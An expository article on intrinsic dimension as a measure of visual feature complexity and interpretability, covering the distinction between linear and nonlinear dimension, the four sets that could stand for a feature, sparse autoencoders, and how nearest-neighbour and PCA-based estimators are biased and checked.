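# Intrinsic dimension as a measure of visual feature complexity and interpretability

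## What intrinsic dimension is, and which dimension of a feature is meant

The intrinsic dimension of a set is the smallest number of independent quantities needed to locate a member of the set. A milestone on a mountain road has a latitude, a longitude and a height, but someone who knows the road needs only the distance from its start to find the milestone, so the road has an intrinsic dimension of one. Robert Bennett coined the term in 1965 for collections of signals. Computer vision researchers now apply it to pieces of images and to the internal states of neural networks that process images.

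Intrinsic dimension appeals to researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks compute in terms people can follow. A computer can estimate it from data alone, whereas asking people to interpret a network's thousands of learned patterns is slow and expensive. It seems likely that a pattern that varies in only a few ways is simple, and that people can describe simple patterns. How far this reasoning holds depends first on which set the dimension describes, because at least four different sets could represent a feature.

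### Pixels, activations and features

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with one brightness value or three colour values. An image patch is a small square cut from the grid. Its values, listed in a fixed order, are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per value. *The Nonlinear Statistics of High-Contrast Patches in Natural Images* (Lee, Pedersen and Mumford, 2003) treats greyscale patches of 3 by 3 pixels as points with nine coordinates. A colour patch with P pixels on a side has 3P² coordinates. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods* (Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2021) classifies images using 6 by 6 colour patches, which have 108 coordinates. Patches with similar values at every pixel are close together in this space, and the geometry described below is based on these distances.

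Each layer of a vision network, starting from the pixels, produces a new list of numbers called activations. The unit that produces each activation is a neuron. Early layers tend to respond to edges and later ones to shapes and whole objects, according to *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023). A list of activations is also a point in a space, with one axis per neuron.

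A feature is a pattern that the activations represent. The easiest place to look for one is a single neuron, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated patterns. One neuron in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) responded strongly to apples, sports and a net-like texture, and most of the neurons examined in one late layer showed some such mixing. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. Under superposition, a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which is a fixed set of proportions in which many neurons are active together.

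Sparse autoencoders are networks that search for such directions by rewriting each list of activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained them on six vision models, mostly with dictionaries of 7,680 directions, ten times the length of the activation list, and allowed 38 directions in each sum. A newer, related method, the block-sparse featurizer that Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) present in *Structuring Sparsity*, uses small subspaces, called blocks, as dictionary entries. A single direction gives only the strength of a feature, while a block also gives a position inside it, so one block for rabbit faces can represent the nose in one region and the eyes in another.

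### Ambient, linear and intrinsic dimension

Ambient dimension is the number of values used to record each point, which is nine for a small grey patch and 108 for the colour patch above. It depends only on the recording format, so it would be the same even if every patch in the collection were identical.

Consider a wire bent into a spring. Its ambient dimension is three. The distance along the wire fixes any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is one. Its linear dimension, the number of straight directions that it takes to hold the set, is three, because no straight line or flat sheet contains a spring. The gap between the last two numbers can be as wide as one likes. Let a single angle θ determine a point with coordinates

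(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos mθ, sin mθ).

As θ completes a full turn, the point traces a closed loop whose intrinsic dimension is one but whose linear span has 2m dimensions. Fel and colleagues note that a small linear span is a stricter condition than a low intrinsic dimension, but they still expect trained networks to meet it. If s concepts are active at once and each spans b directions, the concepts can avoid interfering with one another only when s × b is no larger than the number of neurons, so a concept that spans many directions will interfere with others.

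Thiry and colleagues treat linear dimension as an upper bound on intrinsic dimension, which is correct when the count includes every direction the set occupies. But researchers usually count only the directions that hold most of the variance (95 percent in Thiry and colleagues' case), and that count can fall below the intrinsic dimension. For example, a flat strip of paper thirty times as long as it is wide has two degrees of freedom, but the direction along its length holds 99.9 percent of the variance, so a 95 percent cut-off gives a dimension of one. Two other linear measures can also fall below the intrinsic dimension. The participation ratio counts directions weighted by how evenly they share the variance, and the stable rank divides a set's total squared size by its squared size along the largest direction. Both are barely above one for the strip if it is centred.

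Edges in images illustrate all three notions. Lee and colleagues model an edge as a straight boundary crossing a 3 by 3 pixel patch, with one brightness on each side. Each pixel records the average brightness over its own small square, so pixels on the boundary take intermediate values and the patch changes smoothly as the boundary moves. Four quantities determine the patch: the two brightnesses, the angle of the boundary and its distance from the centre. Subtracting the mean and rescaling every patch to the same contrast removes two of them. The same operation reduces patches in general from nine ambient dimensions to seven. Straight-edge patches occupy only a two-dimensional surface within those seven, with orientation and position as its coordinates.

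If the set is narrowed further to edges that pass through the centre of the patch, only orientation still varies. Turow and Perea (2026), in *An Extended Topological Model For High-Contrast Optical Flow*, describe this set as a circle in a plane, which gives it an intrinsic dimension of one, a linear dimension of two and an ambient dimension of nine. "Edges" can therefore have an intrinsic dimension of one, two or four, depending on whether the set includes off-centre edges and whether brightness and contrast may vary.

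Intrinsic dimension counts only the variation that remains in the recorded set, so it may be lower than the number of quantities that varied in the scene. For example, when the boundary clips only a corner pixel, moving it changes only how much that pixel differs from the other eight. Rescaling to a fixed contrast cancels this change, so a whole range of angles and positions produces the same patch.

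Intrinsic dimension can also vary within a set, which might be a curve in one region and a surface in another. Local intrinsic dimension captures this variation because it is estimated around one point from its near neighbours. *Image patch analysis of sunspots and active regions* (2015) uses it to measure the local complexity of an image. Global intrinsic dimension describes the whole set with one number, often an average of local estimates. Rao, Rußwurm and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations*, computed both for networks that turn a latitude and a longitude into a list of 256 or 512 values. With only two inputs, a smooth network can produce at most a two-dimensional surface, yet distance-based estimates for one of these networks were between 11 and 13. The most likely reason is that the surface folds so finely that, at the spacing of the sampled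 points, neighbours seem to lie in many directions. Any reported dimension is an estimate at some scale, so it can differ in this way from the dimension that the textbook definition gives.

The standard reason to expect low intrinsic dimensions is the manifold hypothesis, which holds that high-dimensional data concentrate around manifolds of much lower dimension instead of spreading evenly through their ambient space. A manifold is a set that looks like ordinary flat space near each of its points, as the surface of the Earth looks like a plane to someone standing on it. In the well-studied case of straight-edge patches, Lee and colleagues found about half of their high-contrast photographic patches near the edge surface, in a region that took up 9 percent of the available volume. The other half lay farther away, so the hypothesis describes where data are dense and does not confine every point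 to a surface. Patches from range images, which record distance instead of brightness, formed tight clusters, and an ideal cluster is a single point, which has dimension zero.

For network activations, Fel and colleagues use a more specific version of the hypothesis, in which each activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds, one for each concept present in the input. They offer this as a model and do not claim that real activations fit it exactly. Neither version implies that the coordinates along a manifold correspond to anything with a name.

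### Four sets that could stand for a feature

Someone who reports "the intrinsic dimension of a feature" may have measured any of the following.

| Set | What one point is | What its dimension is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that activate the feature | The pixel values of one patch | How many ways the input can change while the feature still responds |
| The feature's own activations | The feature's contribution to one list of activations | How much the feature conveys beyond its presence |
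| Dictionary vectors of a family of features | One learned direction | Whether related features form a continuum, and with how many parameters |
| A whole layer's activations | All the values at one layer for one input | How variously the layer responds across a dataset |

The set of patches that activate a feature is closest to what people usually mean by what the feature responds to. Its dimension measures how many independent ways a patch can vary and still activate the feature. A detector for vertical edges at the centre of a patch allows little variation, while a detector for edges of any orientation and position allows more, so the second has the higher dimension even though "edge" is the shorter description. A dog detector would tolerate changes of breed, pose, lighting and background, so its patches would have a very high dimension in pixel space, even though one word describes them.

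The intrinsic dimension depends as much on how the patches are gathered as on the feature. *Perturbation of the Eigenvectors of the Graph Laplacian* (2012) considers the set of all patches from a single image. If the image varies smoothly, this set is a two-dimensional surface whatever the image shows, because a horizontal and a vertical position are enough to specify each patch. A low dimension also doesn't rule out a polysemantic unit. If a neuron responds to edges and also to some unrelated two-parameter texture, its patches form two surfaces, and their union still has a dimension of two.

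A neuron or a single dictionary direction contributes a multiple of one fixed vector, so the dimension of its own activations is at most one by construction, whether the feature is clear or incoherent. Measuring dimension becomes informative for blocks, which can vary along several dimensions but may not use them all. In DINOv3, a large vision model trained without labels, Fel and colleagues found that blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when as many as 16 were available. They call this intrinsic dimensionality, but they computed the stable rank, which is a linear measure.

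In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah considers features that have several dimensions but still combine by addition. Each point on such a feature extends into a ray as the feature grows stronger, so a circle of orientations that can also vary in strength sweeps out a two-dimensional set. The measured dimension is one if the researcher first rescales the activations to remove differences in strength, and two otherwise.

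Each dictionary vector is a single point with no dimension of its own, so the dimension of a family of features is that of the arrangement of its vectors. InceptionV1, an older image classifier, contains a group of neurons that detect curves, each at its own range of orientations, and Fel and colleagues argue that all of them read from one continuous manifold. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds the same splitting in sparse autoencoders, where individual dictionary features cover local pieces of a manifold, such as one for years, and cover the whole only together. If a family had a low dimension, a researcher could infer that dozens of separately listed features are values of one underlying variable, but would learn little about whether any single feature is easy to understand. Olah's test for a true continuum is whether intermediate cases fall in between, for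 instance whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday.

A whole layer's activations contain every feature at once, so the layer's dimension can be high even when each feature is simple. If ten concepts are active in an image and each can vary in three ways, their sum can vary in as many as thirty. The layer's dimension also does not measure how the activations relate to the network's task. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2022) makes this point when it compares local intrinsic dimension with a measure tied to the correct labels. On images of handwritten digits, both measures fell during training, but the dimension showed no consistent order across the hidden layers.

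Even the sign of a relationship can depend on the set being measured. Rao and colleagues correlated dimension with success at tasks such as predicting air temperature from location. Better performance went with higher dimension in the output of the original, frozen network, but with lower dimension in the activations inside a second network trained for the task. They interpret the first dimension as reflecting how much varied information a representation carries, and the second as reflecting how far the task network has compressed it.

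For a neuron tuned to roughly vertical edges, the patches might have a dimension of two, from small changes in angle and position. The neuron's activations have a dimension of one, and so might the family of similar neurons tuned to other angles. The layer that contains them might have a dimension of thirty. All four figures can be correct, but ranking them would make no sense because they come from different spaces, with different distances and different samples. Anyone asking whether the neuron is interpretable has to say which figure they consider relevant.

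### Degrees of freedom and computation

"Complexity" has a second meaning in this literature, and it can point the other way. A feature may be complex because it varies in many ways, or because a network has to do a lot of work to extract it from the pixels. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, measured the work. They took 10,000 features from near the end of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and checked at successive layers how well a simple linear readout could already predict each feature's value. Their score is

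K = 1 − (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ)/n,

where I with subscript ℓ is the information about the feature that the readout obtains from layer ℓ. A feature that is legible from the first layers onward has a low K, and one that becomes legible only at the end has a high K.

Detectors for lines, blurred backgrounds and colours such as those of grass and sky came out as simple, while detectors for ears, structured objects and curves came out as complex. Complexity in this sense can differ from the number of degrees of freedom, and curves are a striking example. At a fixed size, contrast and position, a curve can vary in little except its orientation, so the set of such curves is close to one-dimensional, yet the network needs many layers to isolate it. Grass is probably the reverse, because the network can detect its colour almost immediately, but patches of grass differ blade by blade and should have a high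 dimension.

Scrambled images show that the two notions are independent in principle. In the 2024 study, Fel and colleagues point out that shuffling the pixels of an image destroys no information but can make it much harder to extract. Applying the same shuffle to every patch in a collection preserves the distance between any two patches, because the same pairs of values contribute to it in a different order. The intrinsic dimension is therefore unchanged. A collection of straight edges remains two-dimensional after the shuffle, although an observer would see only scattered light and dark squares.

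### From few degrees of freedom to human understanding

The argument that a feature with low intrinsic dimension is interpretable has three steps. If a feature has few degrees of freedom, it has a short description. If it has a short description, people can put it into words, and if they can put it into words, they understand it. Each step is plausible, but any of them can fail while the others hold.

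A feature with few degrees of freedom needs only a short list of coordinates, but a reader can interpret them only with the map from coordinates to images, and that map may be long. Fel and colleagues account for its length by including a share of the dictionary in the bits needed to transmit an activation, along with which blocks are active, the position within each, and the leftover error. A computer can spread the dictionary's bits over a whole dataset, but a person who meets one feature has to learn the map for that feature alone. Fel and colleagues also found that a higher dimension can shorten the description. Blocks of two to four dimensions described DINOv3's activations in fewer bits than single directions did, since one label for a block replaces separate labels for several directions.

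Patches that can be described with a few numbers may still be impossible to describe in words. Intrinsic dimension measures how many degrees of freedom there are but does not identify them. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own measurements and regards it as an open problem for the field. The shuffled edges are an extreme case, because they have only two parameters, yet a person could say nothing about how the patches look. The shape of the set matters too. *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) objects that dimension alone gives limited knowledge of a manifold, and it studies how strongly the manifold curves. A small step on a gently curved surface can make a small change that people can name, while a small step on a crumpled surface of the same dimension does not. Conversely, people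 have a word for what the dog detector detects, although its patches have a great many degrees of freedom.

A person can describe a feature without fully understanding it. Colin and colleagues tested two abilities separately, asking people either to describe a feature or to click on the part of a new image where they expected it to respond. A person may be able to do one but not the other. Models that scored higher on one task on average tended to score higher on the other, but people's confidence in their descriptions did not track either score well. Of the six models, DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, had the features people described most confidently. Yet people were worst at predicting where those features would respond, and independent participants agreed least on what they were.

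## Estimating the dimension of a set and checking the estimate

A dataset is a finite list of points, and any finite set has dimension zero under the textbook definition. Estimators of intrinsic dimension therefore treat the points as if they came from a continuous set and estimate that set's dimension, as Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) explain for language model activations in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*. The two main approaches are linear methods, which measure how the variance of the whole dataset divides among straight directions, and nearest-neighbour methods, which measure how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from each point. Because nearest-neighbour methods work locally, they can follow a set that curves.

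### Counting straight directions

Principal component analysis (PCA) describes a cloud of points with a new set of axes. The first axis follows the direction in which the points vary most, the second follows the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. To find the axes, a researcher subtracts the mean from every coordinate, computes the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together, and finds the matrix's eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one new axis. With the eigenvalues in decreasing order, λ₁ to λ_D, the usual linear dimensions are

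variance count = the smallest m for which (λ₁ + … + λₘ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_D) ≥ 0.95,

participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

stable rank = (λ₁ + … + λ_D) / λ₁.

Suppose the eigenvalues are 4, 2, 1 and 1, so the total variance is 8. The first three directions hold 87.5 percent of it, so the 95 percent count is 4. The participation ratio is 64/22, or 2.9, and the stable rank is 8/4, or 2. If the four eigenvalues were equal, all three measures would be 4. They differ here because the variance count gives full weight to any direction needed to reach the threshold, even a weak one, while the other two measures give weak directions only partial weight. The count also depends on the threshold the researcher chooses, and would be 3 at 85 percent.

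A curved line and a filled volume can have the same eigenvalues, so none of these measures can distinguish them. Local PCA avoids this problem by applying PCA to each point and its nearest neighbours. A curved surface is nearly flat in a small enough neighbourhood, so the number of large eigenvalues there approximates the intrinsic dimension. A common rule is to count the eigenvalues above 5 percent of the largest and average the counts over all neighbourhoods. Many comparisons leave out local PCA because this cut-off is arbitrary, but Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, found that it often did better than most of the alternatives.

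### From neighbour counts to a dimension

If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours inside. On a sheet the number grows four times, and in a solid eight times. In general the expected number of neighbours within a distance r is

N(r) ≈ n f V r^d,

where n is the number of points in the dataset, f is the density around the centre, V is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius one, and d is the intrinsic dimension. If 10 neighbours lie within a distance of 1 and 80 within a distance of 2, the count has grown by 2³, so d is 3. The density affects both counts equally and cancels.

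Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel turned this growth law into an estimator in 2004. Let T₁, T₂, …, T_K be the distances from a point to its K nearest neighbours, in increasing order. A ball with a fraction u of the radius T_K has a fraction u^d of the volume, so each of the K − 1 nearer neighbours falls inside it with probability u^d. It follows that the logarithm of T_K divided by a nearer neighbour's distance is 1/d on average. The estimator takes the average of these logarithms and inverts it:

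d̂ = (K − 1) / [log(T_K/T₁) + log(T_K/T₂) + … + log(T_K/T_{K−1})].

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that the estimate approaches the true local dimension as the sample grows, provided that K also grows but its share of the sample shrinks toward zero.

If a point's five nearest neighbours are at distances 1.0, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7 and 1.8, the logarithms of 1.8 divided by each of the first four distances are 0.588, 0.325, 0.182 and 0.057, which add up to 1.153. The maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the dimension under which the observed distances are most probable, divides K − 1 by this sum, where K is the number of neighbours. This gives 4/1.153, or 3.5, but on average the estimate is too high by a factor of (K − 1)/(K − 2). Some software removes this bias by dividing K − 2 by the sum instead, which gives 3/1.153, or 2.6.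 Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux give a third version, with K as the numerator, which would give 4.3. The highest and lowest versions differ by only 4 percent with 50 neighbours but by 67 percent with five, and authors do not always state which version they use.

Even without bias, a single local estimate is imprecise. If the assumptions hold exactly, the K − 2 version has a standard deviation of d/√(K − 3), which is 71 percent of the true dimension for five neighbours and 24 percent for 20. The estimate of 2.6 could therefore come from a surface or from a set of four or five dimensions.

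The TwoNN estimator, from Facco, d'Errico and colleagues' *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017), uses only the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ of the distances from a point to its second and first nearest neighbours. The volume of the ball that reaches the first neighbour and the volume of the shell between the first and second follow the same probability distribution, whose scale depends only on the density of points. Dividing one volume by the other cancels the density, and the probability that μ exceeds m is then m^(−d), where d is the intrinsic dimension. The second neighbour should therefore be more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of the points in a plane, but for only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions.

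If F(μ) is the fraction of points whose ratio is at most μ, then

−log(1 − F(μ)) = d log μ.

A researcher computes the ratio μ for every point, sorts the ratios, plots the left side of the formula against log μ and fits a straight line through the origin. The slope is the estimated dimension. Facco and colleagues leave out the largest 10 percent of ratios because a few extreme values can change the slope. On 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with very long tails, the estimate was 6 with every ratio included and 22 without the largest 10 percent. On points from a rolled-up sheet, the estimate was 2.01 in both cases.

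| Measure | Main assumption | Main cost for n points with D values each |
|---|---|---|
| Variance count | Directions beyond the threshold do not matter | The covariance matrix (about nD² steps) and all its eigenvalues (about D³) |
| Participation ratio | Variance is a fair weight for a direction | The covariance matrix alone, since its squared entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues |
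| Stable rank | The strongest direction is a sensible unit for the others | The total variance and one eigenvalue, usually a few passes through the data |
| Levina–Bickel | Out to the K-th neighbour, the set is nearly flat and evenly populated | A search for K neighbours of every point, about n²D steps by direct comparison |
| TwoNN | The same, but only out to the second neighbour, with one dimension throughout | A search for two neighbours of every point, close to n log n steps with specialised methods |

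For large collections, the neighbour search takes most of the computing time. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) reduce it in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* by computing local estimates only at a random fraction of the images, called anchors, while still searching the whole dataset for each anchor's neighbours. This does not change the expected result. In *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026) measured the loss in precision with their own estimator. Using 2,500 anchors in sets of 500,000 points raised the average error from 6.4 to 6.9 percent. Discarding all but 2,500 points would have raised it to about 10 percent, because the remaining neighbours would have been farther apart.

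### Averaging local estimates and choosing the number of neighbours

Levina and Bickel averaged their local estimates in the ordinary way. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed averaging the inverses and then inverting the result, and Pope and colleagues adopted this correction:

d̄ = n / (1/d̂₁ + 1/d̂₂ + … + 1/d̂ₙ).

Local estimates of 2 and 6 have an ordinary mean of 4 but a corrected mean of 3. The correction amounts to pooling the logarithms from all the points and inverting once, which prevents a few points with almost equal neighbour distances from dominating. The difference is largest when K is small. At K = 3, the ordinary mean of the K − 1 version is about twice the true dimension, and at K = 2 its expected value is infinite. Both averages assume that the set has a single dimension. A researcher who suspects that the set mixes unrelated patterns should check the spread of the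 local estimates before averaging them.

Using too few neighbours (K) gives noisy estimates, while using too many takes in regions where the set has curved away or the density has changed. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tested different values of K on 1,000 points from a five-dimensional sphere. As K rose from 5 to 750, the local PCA estimates rose and the Levina–Bickel estimates fell, and most methods settled between K = 20 and K = 50. That range is a reasonable place to start, but it comes from a test on one smooth shape without noise.

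For photographs, by contrast, Pope and colleagues' Levina–Bickel estimates rose with the number of neighbours, K. Between K = 3 and K = 20, the estimate rose from 7 to 13 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose photographs have 150,528 values each. The order of the datasets by dimension stays nearly the same as K changes. Pope and colleagues state that it does not depend on K, but CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, has a lower estimate than the object photographs of CIFAR-100 at K = 5 and a higher one at K = 10. The choice of K can therefore decide which of two similar collections appears more complex, so it is safer to report estimates for several values.

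### Which way the errors go

The most persistent error comes from having too few points for the dimension. For neighbours to lie within a tenth of the width of a set, the set needs roughly 10^d points, which is easy for a surface and impossible for a 30-dimensional set. With fewer points, the nearest neighbours are far away. A ball of radius r that reaches them extends past the edge of the set or far around its curve, so the number of points inside grows more slowly than r^d and the estimate is too low. The ratio between the second and first neighbour distances also approaches 1 as the dimension rises. Its median is 2 on a line, 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.02 in forty, so at high dimensions a small distortion of the distances has a large effect on the estimate.

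Ong and colleagues report that, on 2,500 points from a ten-dimensional sphere, TwoNN estimated the dimension as 9.4 and Levina–Bickel as 9.3. The shortfall grew as they raised the dimension to 40. Five of the eight estimators that Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tested also underestimated the dimension of spheres of up to 20 dimensions, although using 100 neighbours out of 1,000 points probably made the bias worse for some of them. Because of this bias, researchers often call an estimate a lower bound. Schulte and Rügamer object that lower bounds can rank two sets correctly only if the bias behaves consistently across them.

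Noise, by contrast, inflates estimates at small scales. If each point on a surface shifts slightly in many other directions, the surface gains thickness. Neighbours much farther apart than this thickness still appear to lie on a surface, while closer neighbours appear to fill a volume. Collecting more data can make the problem worse because it brings neighbours closer together. In Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux's tests, all eight estimators gave higher estimates as noise increased. TwoNN was among the most sensitive because it uses only the two nearest points.

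Curvature biases estimates made from large neighbourhoods, and the direction of the bias depends on the method. A curved neighbourhood extends into more straight directions than the set has dimensions, so local PCA gives too high an estimate. On a sphere of more than two dimensions, the number of neighbours grows more slowly than r^d at large distances, so the Levina–Bickel estimate is too low. Where a set folds back on itself, a large ball can include a neighbouring fold and make any of these estimates too high. The bias depends on the size of the neighbourhood relative to the radius of curvature, so when Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux changed the radius of a sphere from 0.01 to 100, the estimates hardly changed, because the distances between neighbours grew in the same proportion. Noisy data lead to what they call the noise–curvature dilemma, in which noise distorts estimates from small neighbourhoods,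 curvature distorts estimates from large ones, and there may be no size that avoids both.

Uneven density can bias the estimate in either direction. Around a point in a dense core, neighbours become sparser with distance, so their count grows too slowly and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high for a point in a sparse gap beside a dense region, because the count grows too quickly once it reaches that region. TwoNN reduces both errors because it requires even density only out to each point's second-nearest neighbour.

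Duplicates have a larger effect. An exact copy of a point lies at distance zero, so the logarithm is infinite and the local estimate is zero. In a pooled average, a single copy makes the whole estimate zero unless the software excludes it. Near-copies also lower the estimate, but less severely. Their effect is strongest at small K, where one tiny distance contributes a large share of the sum, and may explain why Pope and colleagues' estimates for photographs were lowest at K = 3. Ties raise the estimate instead. Pixel values are usually whole numbers, so two neighbours of a small patch can lie at exactly the same distance from it, which makes the ratio of their distances 1 and its logarithm 0.

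### Checking an estimate

The basic check is to run the same estimator on synthetic sets of known dimension, with the same number of points and neighbours and a plausible amount of noise. Spheres and rolled-up sheets are standard choices, but they are much simpler than images. Pope and colleagues instead used pictures of basenji dogs from BigGAN, a network that generates an image from a list of 128 numbers. They fixed all but ten of the numbers at zero and varied the rest. Because the network is a smooth function of those ten inputs, its images form a set of at most ten dimensions. The Levina–Bickel estimates converged to around ten. The method can therefore work on images with thousands of pixels, though generated images lack the camera noise of photographs, and most of the real collections had estimates well above ten.

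Researchers can also check whether the estimate holds at different scales. Removing points at random leaves the remaining neighbours farther apart, so a plot of the estimate against the number of points shows how it depends on scale. (Sampling anchors doesn't do this, because the neighbours still come from the full dataset.) Facco and colleagues tried this on 50,000 points from a plane with faint noise in 20 other directions. The estimate stayed close to 2 at around 1,000 points and rose as they added more, because neighbours had become close enough for the noise to affect it. They take the value where the estimate levels off as the relevant dimension. For images of a sculpted face that vary in two angles of pose and one of lighting, that value was 3.5, close to the expected 3. For handwritten twos, it was 13.4, between 300 and 500 images, and the full set of 1,032 gave a higher estimate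 that they attribute to noise.

Thinning wastes data, and the smallest samples give erratic estimates. Gride, an extension of TwoNN, keeps every point and compares the distances to farther neighbours, such as the second and fourth or the 32nd and 64th. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, applied Gride to a noisy two-dimensional cloud. Its estimates approached 2 faster and fluctuated less than those from TwoNN with thinning, and they took half the computation. When Gride estimates are plotted against neighbour distance, noise raises them at the shortest distances. If the plot has no flat stretch, the set has no single dimension over the distances the sample covers, and reporting one number would be misleading.

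Agreement between estimators is a weaker check than it seems, because many share assumptions. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues found that TwoNN and Levina–Bickel gave almost identical estimates on language-model activations, but both use ratios of neighbour distances, so many distortions would affect them in the same way. The two do not always agree, though. In preliminary tests, Pope and colleagues found TwoNN's estimates unreasonable for some natural and generated images.

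A more independent comparison uses a method such as FisherS, which infers the dimension from how widely the directions of the points spread after rescaling. When Rao and colleagues applied it to satellite images encoded by ResNet50, FisherS gave 0.9, while three distance-based methods gave between 8 and 11. For their location network SatCLIP-L40, FisherS gave the higher estimate, 8.1 compared with 2.0 from Levina–Bickel. Gaps this wide mean that at least one method's assumptions fail badly, but we can't tell which method's from the estimates alone.

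Ong and colleagues checked dimension estimates without using neighbours, by training autoencoders on handwritten digits. These networks squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. When the narrow layer was as wide as the TwoNN estimate, the reconstruction error was 21 percent higher than when its width matched their own larger estimate. Widening the layer beyond their estimate did not help. This suggests that the TwoNN estimate was too low, but the check is biased towards large estimates because an autoencoder may need more units than the set has dimensions. For example, a closed loop has an intrinsic dimension of one, but a continuous code needs at least two numbers to reproduce it.

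### Newer estimators

Work from 2025 and 2026 addresses the underestimation, the curvature and the choice of scale separately. Ong and colleagues' estimator, L2N2, targets underestimation. In its simplest form it uses the same ratio r₂/r₁ as TwoNN but takes the logarithm twice. In large samples, the average of −log log(r₂/r₁) over all points approaches log d + 0.577 whatever the density, and solving for d gives the dimension. The second logarithm keeps very small and very large values from dominating the average.

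In small samples, L is still nearly linear in log d, but the slope is below one (0.91 for 1,000 points). Ong and colleagues fit the line to Gaussian clouds of the same size and known dimension, then use it to convert L into an estimate of dimension. On 24 benchmark shapes with 2,500 points each, L2N2 had an average error of 10.0 percent, compared with 11.0 for both TwoNN and Gride, 16.0 for Levina–Bickel and 23.1 for local PCA. On spheres of 10 to 40 dimensions, L2N2's estimates stayed close to the true dimension, while the other neighbour methods were less accurate.

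Much of that improvement probably comes from the calibration, since both methods start from the same ratios and a researcher could calibrate TwoNN the same way. Calibration also requires a rough idea of the dimension beforehand. Ong and colleagues fitted the line over dimensions 1 to 20 for the benchmark and 10 to 40 for most of the real datasets.

The noise results for L2N2 and TwoNN need more caution. With slight noise on a six-dimensional sphere, L2N2 gave an estimate of 6.2 and TwoNN gave 8.6. Both estimators are functions of the same ratios, so their estimates should not differ this much under the same noise. The TwoNN figure comes from an earlier survey, whose set-up may have been different.

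CA-PCA (Anna Gilbert and Kevin O'Neill, 2025) corrects local PCA for curvature. In a flat, evenly filled ball of radius one, the d eigenvalues along the surface are all 1/(d + 2) and the rest are zero. On a curved surface, some of the variance lies in the other directions. CA-PCA treats the neighbourhood as curved instead of flat, adds a calculated share of that variance back to the surface directions, and chooses the dimension that then fits best. On Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux's five-dimensional sphere, its estimates were stable over the whole range of K and converged with fewer points than local PCA needed. On a sphere with strong ripples, its estimates degraded more than those of the neighbour-distance methods but less than those of local PCA.

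In *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification*, Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2026) make the choice of neighbourhood part of the estimation instead of leaving it to the user.

### Linear and nonlinear dimension in neural networks

The choice between a linear and a nonlinear measure can change a study's conclusion, as work on language models shows. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues gave seven Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, sets of 10,000 sequences of 17 words each. They recorded each layer's activations at the last token (unit of text) and measured their dimension with TwoNN and with a 99 percent variance count. The TwoNN estimates stayed around ten across all model widths, the number of values in each activation list. The variance count rose in a nearly straight line with width, reaching the thousands in the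 largest models.

On The Pile, a large collection of ordinary text, each additional 1,000 units of width was associated with about 810 more linear dimensions but only 1.7 more intrinsic dimensions. Even at that slower rate, 4,000 extra units would add about seven intrinsic dimensions, a large increase relative to an estimate of around ten. On meaningful sentences from an artificial grammar, the slopes of the TwoNN estimates against width were not statistically distinguishable from zero, but seven models may be too few to detect a small trend.

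Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues conclude that wider models spread their activations over more linear directions while keeping them on a set with few degrees of freedom. Part of the linear result could instead come from a little independent variation in every unit. If these contributions together exceed 1 percent of the variance, the number of directions needed to explain 99 percent of it will rise with width even if the main structure is flat.

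Other evidence supports a real difference between linear and intrinsic dimension. Shuffling the words in each sentence raised the linear dimension and lowered the intrinsic dimension. Rao and colleagues found that, in networks that encode locations, PCA counts rose with the length of the output while the intrinsic dimension stayed relatively stable.

The experiment also exposed weaknesses in the linear measures. In the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, fewer than 50 directions accounted for 99 percent of the variance in some layers on shuffled text, because a few units had enormous values that dominated the variance. The participation ratio also sometimes fell below the TwoNN estimate. This is possible because the ratio corresponded to only 60 to 80 percent of the variance here, and a set's linear dimension must be at least as large as its intrinsic dimension only when it counts every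 direction the set occupies. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues applied that rule to the participation ratio and dismissed the low values as nonsensical.

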